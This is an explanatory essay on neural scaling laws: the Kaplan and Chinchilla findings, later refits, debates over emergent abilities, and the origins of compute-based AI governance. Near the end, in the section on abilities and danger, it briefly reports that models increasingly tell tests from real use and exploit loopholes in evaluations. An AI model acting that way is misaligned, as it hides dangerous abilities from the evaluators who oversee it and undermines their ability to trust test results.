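# Neural scaling laws as a basis for AI governance and the AI race: what they support and what they do not

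## What did the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies find?

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to the resources used to train it. For a language model, those resources are the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of arithmetic operations used in training, known as training compute. Researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published the best-known set in January 2020, in a paper led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. In March 2022, a DeepMind team with Jordan Hoffmann as first author reached a different conclusion about how to divide a training budget between model size and text, and built a model called Chinchilla to test it. Researchers still refer to "Kaplan scaling" and "Chinchilla scaling". The studies matter for policy because laws and chip controls now use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability,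 and these formulas are the main measured link between compute and model quality.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats the process on more text. By convention, N stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

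The loss, L, measures how poorly a model predicts text, and training reduces it. It is the average, over a large body of text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model with a loss of 1.94 is about as uncertain as someone picking among seven equally likely tokens, since e^1.94 is about 7. No model can reach zero, because even a perfect reader cannot know exactly how a sentence will continue. This randomness sets a minimum loss, and only the loss above it, called the reducible loss, can shrink as models and datasets grow.

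Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The same abbreviation often means operations per second, but here it means a total. C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four. By this estimate, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

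Both studies fit power laws. In its simplest form, a power law for compute is reducible loss = k × C^−α, where C is compute, k is a constant and the exponent α is a small positive number. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(reducible loss) = log k − α log C, a straight line with slope −α. This is why the well-known charts, whose axes increase by factors of ten, show straight lines. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 10^−α, and that halving this loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. The line is also straight only over a limited range, because a model with very little data does no better than a best guess, and with a great deal of data its error levels off at a minimum.

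### Kaplan: put the money into size

Researchers had observed that error falls along such a line before either study. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu took strong models for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and trained versions of them on subsets of the same dataset, each about twice the size of the last. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. Most existing theory predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, so the models improved much more slowly with additional data than the theory suggested. A better model design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

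Kaplan and colleagues asked a wider question about one kind of network, the transformer, which is the design behind nearly all large language models. Their training text, WebText2, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 23 billion tokens in all. They varied the size of the model from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the dataset from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, and they also varied the network's depth, width and other features of its shape. Shape turned out to matter very little. A squat network of 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and each gave a power law so long as neither of the other two was holding the model back:

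- With ample data and training to the end, loss falls as N^−0.076. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%.
- With a large model and limited data, loss falls as D^−0.095. Ten times the tokens cuts it by about 20%.
- With a limited compute budget, divided in the best way, loss falls as C^−0.050. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%.

The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). As models trained on WebText2 improved on that dataset, they also improved on books, Wikipedia and other web text, though they did worse on this unfamiliar material by a roughly constant amount.

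A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a large model on little text and training a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues favored the large model, writing that "big models may be more important than big data". In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times more compute should therefore build a model a little over five times larger and train it on not quite twice the text. They also found that training should stop early, at a loss about 10% above where the model would eventually settle.

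Kaplan et al. had no theory that explained the laws, and said that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them. They also noticed that their equations eventually contradict each other. If data grows as slowly as the compute rule recommends, the predicted loss eventually drops below the minimum that amount of data allows. They estimated that this happens at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point. The theory is still missing. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes scaling laws as a remarkably consistent empirical finding that belongs to an idealised limit of unconstrained models and data.

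Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla: as much data as size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, re-examined how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways.

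One was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and then, for every level of compute, look up which run had the lowest loss. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the losses at each budget form a valley: models to the left are too small, models to the right have read too little, and the bottom marks the best size. The remaining method fitted a single formula to all the final losses at once:

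L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split minimises L while keeping 6ND equal to the compute budget. At that minimum, a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens reduce the loss by the same amount, which means that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Because α and β are close together, that exponent is close to a half. The formula gave 0.46, the valleys 0.49 and the lookup method 0.50, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold. If compute grows a thousandfold, Kaplan's recipe gives a model about 155 times larger trained on six or seven times the text, while Chinchilla's gives about 32 times of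 each.

By this estimate, the largest models of the time were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. A model trained with Gopher's compute should have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one at the upper end of that range, using the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
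|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost all the tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Its average also exceeded the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also took less compute to run.

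According to the published formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 nats to its loss and its limited training data adds 0.25, for a total of 1.99 including the formula's constant term. Training on 1% more text would have reduced the loss about four times as much as adding 1% more parameters. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the total is 1.94.

The comparison tested a prediction made before the model existed, and the prediction was right. But the test rests on two large training runs with nothing in between, and they differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly altered tokeniser and a somewhat different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a bend in their curves at high compute, which they took as a sign that they might still be overestimating the best model size. In *Chinchilla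 Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted part of the data and found that the exact constants needed correcting. Their refit still supported the broad conclusion that model size and data should grow equally, with an exponent of 0.51 for size.

The Chinchilla result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule is meant to give the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model, which matters to a company that expects millions of users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes developers who train small models far past the 20-to-1 ratio. They accept a higher loss than the same training budget could achieve in exchange for a model that costs less each time someone uses it.

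### Why the two disagreed

The two studies measured what looks like the same quantity and got 0.73 and 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Developers usually shrink it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so a model they examined partway through had not yet benefited from the small final steps, and short training looked worse than it was. Two later papers found that this explanation, though plausible, accounts for little of the gap.

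The discrepancy came mainly from how Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model uses a table to turn each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, and the entries in that table are called embedding parameters. Kaplan's team left them out of both N and C because the curves looked cleaner that way. The omission matters in small models but hardly at all in a model with a hundred billion parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) fitted a relationship to Chinchilla's model designs in which embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million, and under 5% when it has a billion. Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, which spans the sizes where this share changes fastest.

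Pearce and Song tested the idea without any large training runs. They rewrote Chinchilla's published formula in terms of non-embedding parameters, used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models of Kaplan's sizes, and fitted a power law to the result. The exponent was 0.74, or 0.78 with the refitted constants, even though the data came from Chinchilla's formula. They then trained five models with at most 5 million parameters each and analysed the same runs twice. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

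The same correction removes much of a second difference between the studies, in how fast loss falls with compute. Pearce and Song put Chinchilla's exponent at 0.155, or 0.178 on the refit, and Kaplan's at 0.057 (before his team adjusted for batch size, which lowered it to 0.050). The difference comes partly from the embeddings and the small scale, and partly from Kaplan's formula, which has no minimum loss and so treats all of the loss as removable with more compute.

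Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the discrepancy with over 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan's set-up and got an exponent of 0.84 on one of their two datasets, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before the batch-size adjustment brought it to 0.73. Then they changed one thing at a time. Counting the operations in the network's final layer, which Kaplan had left out along with the embeddings, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Next they shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models had to train on more text than they needed in order to finish it, and fixing this lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tailoring the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann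 had proposed, lowered it only to 0.57. Choosing the batch size and other optimiser settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with a constant learning rate.

Porian's experiments are about as large as Kaplan's and much smaller than Hoffmann's, so they are better evidence of how Kaplan's number arose than of what happens at the frontier. Pearce and Song work at a smaller scale still. Even so, the case for growing model size and training data at roughly equal rates is strong. The two papers used different methods and agree on the largest single cause of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher.

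Policy based on a fitted line can go wrong even when the line fits the data closely. In Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's set-up, the power law explained 99.9% of the variation, but its exponent was still badly off. The errors all came from small models and shrink as models grow, so the close fit gave no sign of the problem. Developers extrapolated Kaplan's law by several orders of magnitude and, by Hoffmann's account, spent very large sums on models that were too large for their training data. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's way of coupling size and data with Chinchilla's exponents. On one grid of runs, it has about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models, though hardly any advantage at the most distant points.

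### What ten times more compute buys

The same curves that encouraged developers to scale up also show that large reductions in loss require far more compute. If loss falls with compute C as C^−0.050, Kaplan's exponent, then halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

Chinchilla's formula gives a gentler figure for a different quantity. When a developer divides each budget in the best way, the reducible loss falls as C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β). The published values give 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154. Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70, which removes about 30% of it. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, and using the split that the formula itself prefers, the sequence runs like this:

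| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.77 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the row above it and brings a smaller improvement: 0.07 nats, then 0.05, then 0.035. Each improvement is 30% of the loss that can still be removed, so the gains shrink as less remains. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that power laws imply diminishing returns. The line looks like constant progress only because equal steps along its horizontal axis represent equal multiples of compute. Progress is constant over time only if spending on compute keeps multiplying.

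The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the scaling paradox. In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, he writes that Kaplan's three charts give a deceptive impression that the error is falling to very low levels with no sign of diminishing returns. He told 80,000 Hours that developers halved the error by using a million times more compute, and that halving it again would take another factor of a million, which is probably out of reach. He accepts that the relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, but calls it "a pretty bad scaling relationship". In his summary of the essay in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he describes the scaling up of frontier models as "a huge success" but says the laws behind it show extremely poor returns. On this reading, progress was fast because the inputs grew enormously, and the curves give no reason to expect large gains from small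 increases in inputs.

Ord is right that reducing loss takes steeply more compute, but his figure of a million needs care because it comes from Kaplan's formula, which has no floor and so counts loss that no model could ever remove. On Chinchilla's fit, no amount of compute can halve the total loss from 1.93, because 1.69 of it is the floor, while halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute. This factor is very sensitive to the exponent. It falls to about 50 with the refitted constants, and rises to nearly a thousand with the exponent of about 0.1 from Porian and colleagues' best-tuned runs. The full range, from 50 to a million, carries over to any forecast of what the next tenfold increase in spending will bring. In all of these estimates, each further halving multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. Even at a factor of 90, cutting the reducible loss to a quarter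 takes more than 8,000 times the compute.

A harder question for Ord's reading is whether reduction in loss is the right measure of progress. Kaplan and colleagues thought that once a model nears the lowest achievable loss, even a small further reduction might bring a large gain in quality. The Chinchilla experiment offers some support. By the published formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.06 nats, about 3% of the total, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on exams.

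## What can the curves predict, and where do they stop?

Policy arguments rely on the link between loss and ability that the Chinchilla experiment suggested. Anyone who uses scaling laws to argue that models will become dangerous enough to regulate assumes that a line fitted to small models holds for much larger ones, that lower loss brings particular abilities, and that those abilities make a model dangerous. The evidence is strongest for the first assumption and weakest for the third.

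### From small models to larger ones

The best-known successful forecast is of GPT-4's final loss, which OpenAI's engineers predicted shortly after the training run began. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method. The engineers fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. They measured the loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. A forecast made in advance, across four orders of magnitude of compute, is much better evidence than a close fit to runs that have already finished. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute.

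Other teams have since extrapolated more openly. Held and the Marin Community released the Delphi language models in 2026. According to the title of their write-up, as cited in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, their scaling laws extrapolate 300 times past the fit. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data, using only runs below 10¹⁹ FLOP, and then tested it on five larger models trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. All five came within 1% of the predicted loss.

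The Chinchilla formula needed correction. Besiroglu's team, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points by reading the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, and refitted the formula to them. The published constants fit those points badly, and *Chinchilla Scaling* traces this to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also averaged its errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit.

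The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann's team gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had fewer than 500. The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas Hoffmann's other two methods and the corrected fit give about 20, which is close to the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

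So the advice on how to split a budget still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in several ways. The estimate of how much further scaling can reduce loss is less secure. The corrected loss floor is 1.82 nats, up from 1.69. With the corrected constants, a model like Chinchilla has about 0.16 nats of reducible loss left, compared with 0.24 under the published ones. A forecaster who used the published formula would overestimate the remaining room for improvement by about half.

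Even with a correct fitting procedure, different curves can fit the same data about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Chinchilla's formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and the runs behind Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of this spread arises because the usual procedure often misses the best fit, but on artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

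This is compatible with OpenAI's success. The curve is nearly flat at the far end, so a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. Under Chinchilla's published formula, a 1% error in loss changes the compute estimate by a factor of nearly two at Chinchilla's own scale, and by a factor of about four at a thousand times that scale. A developer who has already fixed the budget can therefore forecast the loss well. A regulator usually needs to estimate how much compute it takes to reach a given level, which is much more uncertain.

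### When the data runs short

Researchers fitted Chinchilla's formula to models trained on plenty of text, with no repetition. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) describe how the formula fails when data is scarce and developers train on it repeatedly. As the amount of data approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, although a model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of only ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. With a fixed amount of data, the formula predicts that a bigger model is always better, but a real network that is large relative to its data can overfit, meaning that it memorises the data and predicts new text worse. The formula also uses one symbol, D, for both the number of different tokens and the total number of tokens used in training, which differ when any data is repeated.

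Bryant and Liu's replacement is:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

Here E and N keep their earlier meanings, L₀ is the loss of the model that guesses evenly, T counts every token read, including repeats, and D counts only distinct tokens. The terms a/N^α and b/T^β are the penalties for a small model and for short training, much as in Chinchilla's formula. The new term, cN^γ/D^δ, is the penalty for overfitting, which rises with model size and falls with the amount of distinct data. When data is plentiful and the model reads it once, the expression reduces to Chinchilla's.

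With the extra term, the formula implies that any fixed dataset has a best model size, beyond which loss rises even with unlimited compute. In an experiment on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Bryant and Liu found that the best size was around 250,000 parameters. They also tested several formulas on nine sets of runs, four of their own and five from earlier studies of language models. In each test, they held out the runs with the most compute or the most data and predicted them from the rest. The standard formula was off by about 2% on the highest-compute runs in Chinchilla's own data, and by about 9% on runs that repeated training text. Its error was about as large on Porian's runs, which don't repeat text, so repetition is not the only case it handles poorly. The new formula had the smallest error in 16 of the 18 tests, typically two-thirds that of the best alternative.

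Bryant and Liu add that every formula of this kind holds only for one type of network, one mix of data and one training recipe. OpenAI met this condition because its engineers trained the small models the same way as the large one, but a government cannot meet it when comparing models from different companies at the same level of compute.

### From loss to abilities

People buy or fear a model for what it can do rather than for its loss, so OpenAI's engineers also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. They based their predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered them before its training ended. They excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

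The method covered only problems that every model, including the smallest, could solve at least once given many attempts. It could not have covered abilities that small models lack altogether, which are the ones that would most worry a regulator. OpenAI conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and gave the example of a task on which larger models had been getting steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

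A year earlier, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later did better than guessing with much the same design.

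Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score models. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it passes with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
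|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task has several steps and is scored all-or-nothing, a model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 90% appears to learn nothing for a long time and then acquire the skill suddenly. With a score that gives partial credit, the same outputs show gradual progress. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer also produced the effect on purpose by applying all-or-nothing scoring to an image model, a type of model in which nobody had claimed to see emergence.

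Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six of their tasks they measured loss as well as accuracy, and the loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still at chance. They thought scoring could only partly explain the sudden jumps, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps to mark. They also could not tell from the smooth improvement in loss at what scale accuracy would rise sharply.

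*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, finds that performance on some tasks stays flat until a model's loss falls below a particular value, and only then begins to rise. They write that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). If they are right, loss is a better guide to abilities than size or compute, but someone still has to train a model past the tipping point to locate it.

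Even if Schaeffer's argument is entirely right, governments still face the problem that worried Wei, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program runs or it fails, and an intruder who completes nine of the ten stages of a break-in has not broken in. For tasks like these, the harsh score in the right-hand column of the table is the one that measures usefulness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that is sudden on a pass-or-fail test and gradual on a finer one should count as emergent. The label matters little for policy. Gradual progress on a finer measure may give advance warning, but only if somebody has chosen that measure beforehand and knows how high it must go before the task becomes feasible. Stanford HAI goes much further in its account of Schaeffer's paper, claiming in a heading that artificial general intelligence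 will be foreseeable. Schaeffer's result does not support that, since it is easier to find a smooth measure for a known ability than for one no model has yet shown.

Abilities can also jump without any change to the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once users asked models to work step by step. This changed neither the models' training compute nor their loss.

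### How well can anyone predict test scores?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted performance against loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common orderly progress is. Performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to read.

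The choice of text used to measure loss also mattered. On a reading-comprehension task, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Lourie's team also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and the trends looked different on three of them. In one case, a trend seemed to be missing because the models' losses were too similar for it to show.

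Lourie and colleagues drew all their data from two existing projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may fix some of the problems they found. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by Krajewski and colleagues, supports that view. They fitted accuracy directly to compute, without predicting loss first, using runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error under 3 percentage points. Their models came from one controlled set-up, and they excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Like OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval, the method works for abilities that models have already begun to show.

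The fullest evidence from 2026 comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, most of them with openly available weights. Instead of predicting what a typical model will score, they estimated what the best ones can attain at a given level of compute, by drawing a line that 98% of models should fall below. An S-shaped curve described that line well:

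score = y₀ + H/(1 + e^−(a + bz))

where z is the logarithm of the compute used to train the base model, y₀ is the starting level, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable score was 83% on following instructions, 56% on a hard test of general knowledge and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the line of best attainable scores to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models repeatedly scored above it. The best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94%, while the score on the knowledge test rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the rise in mathematics may come from longer training, since the comparison holds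 size fixed but lets compute vary. Much of it plausibly comes from post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product. Raw models scored well below the line in mathematics but close to it on the knowledge test.

These results are encouraging for estimating abilities from compute, but the check covered only levels of compute that the older models had already reached. It shows that the relation lasts over time but doesn't test whether it extends to bigger models. Compute also improved the forecast only modestly. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

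High test scores also don't guarantee that a model is useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model with 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. Their clearest example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved on its predecessors as scaling laws would suggest. GPT-5 then outperformed it on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions, probably with less training compute. One withdrawal is weak evidence that lower loss has stopped being useful, because a company may drop a better model that costs too much to run. But it does show that a developer can get the predicted improvement and still decide the model isn't worth continuing to sell.

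### From abilities to danger

Even if the curves predicted a model's abilities exactly, their formulas would contain only parameters, tokens and compute, and would leave out most of what determines whether a model causes harm.

Training after the main run changes how a model uses its abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from its initial training on text. The later training made the model more factual and brought its behaviour closer to what its developers wanted, but on average it did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after. Two models can therefore have the same knowledge and the same exam scores even though one refuses a dangerous request and the other complies.

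The content of the training data also matters, but the formulas only count tokens. Bengio and colleagues describe removing sexual material from training data as an increasingly effective way to make it harder to generate intimate images of people without their consent. Replacing that material with the same amount of harmless data would leave N, D and C unchanged.

The risk a finished model poses to the public also depends on the safeguards around it. In 2025, several companies could not rule out, after testing, that their new models might help a novice develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra protections. How well those protections worked did not depend on how much compute went into training. The risk also depends on who has access to the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and restrict sensitive uses to people it has vetted.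 Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, users can run the model themselves and get around many of those controls.

A ranking of models by training compute would give little idea of where voice-cloning scams come from. Criminals have used cloned voices to impersonate executives and relatives, and have tricked some company officers into transferring millions. These scams rely on an ordinary ability, imitating a voice, and they succeed because victims are easy to fool. In one study, listeners mistook the cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Many of the tools are free or cheap and take no technical skill to use.

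Ability still matters, and for some harms it matters most. A model that cannot find flaws in software is of little help to someone who wants to exploit them. For harms that require great skill, a reliable upper limit on ability would also limit risk, and this is the best argument for taking compute seriously as a warning sign. The attainable scores that Zhang and colleagues estimated come closest to such a limit. But the one for mathematics rose within a few years, and none of their six benchmarks measures help with weapons or cyberattacks. Direct testing for dangerous abilities fills some of that gap, but it has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

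The *International AI Safety Report* says that scaling laws have held over six orders of magnitude of model size, and that developers and investors have good reason to use them as a guide. But Bengio and colleagues call the laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". Researchers infer them from existing models, and the pattern may break down at levels of compute or data not yet reached.

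## How did compute become a lever of AI governance?

The idea of governing AI through its computing hardware is almost two years older than the Kaplan paper. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues raised it in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018). They suggested monitoring the inputs to AI systems, as inspectors already monitor fissile material and chemical plants, and gave computing hardware as the obvious example. Much of the proposal consisted of questions about how feasible it would be to monitor the world's computing resources, what anyone could do with the information, and whether another input would suit the purpose better.

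Six years later, a group of nineteen researchers had worked out detailed answers, and the US government already required companies to report training runs above a set amount of compute. The scaling laws, which appeared during those six years, played a part in the policy but did not produce it.

### Before the laws

Tim Hwang, a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, made a fuller case in March 2018 in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Hwang (2018) complained that writers on AI policy mentioned computing power only as what had made recent progress possible. He looked instead at who designs and makes the chips, and where. He argued that hardware production is more centralised, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation than software and data, which makes it "one tangible point of control". Governments already had tools to influence it, such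 as export controls and support for domestic chipmakers.

Hwang had no scaling law to show that compute mattered, so he relied on recent history. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, became the first entry in a well-known image-recognition contest with an error rate below 25%, after older methods had missed that mark in the two previous years. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, had learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, which suggested that a developer with enough compute could sometimes do without data. Hwang also warned that compute might not remain a lever of governance. Researchers might find ways to train on far fewer examples, and worries about access to hardware would give them a reason to try.

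Two months later, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the number of operations in well-known training runs since 2012, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. The compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. At the two-year doubling of Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold. They measured compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while algorithmic innovation and data are hard to track. They wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, but they gave no formula for the relationship. The policy advice in a later addendum was to consider more funding for academic AI research, since some of it was becoming too expensive for universities, and did not include restricting anyone's compute.

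AI Impacts took up the figures the next day in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and in July Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) examined what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast. But according to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. The 2018 chart was a poor guide to how much compute developers would use, and it was never meant to show how much their models would improve.

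### The bet on GPT-3

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had set out his belief in scale in 2017, in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It was about AI in general rather than language models. The date is a little doubtful, because he also remembers that OpenAI's first GPT model had just come out, which happened in June 2018. On either date, he held the belief well before January 2020, when the Kaplan paper, of which he was the last author, quantified it.

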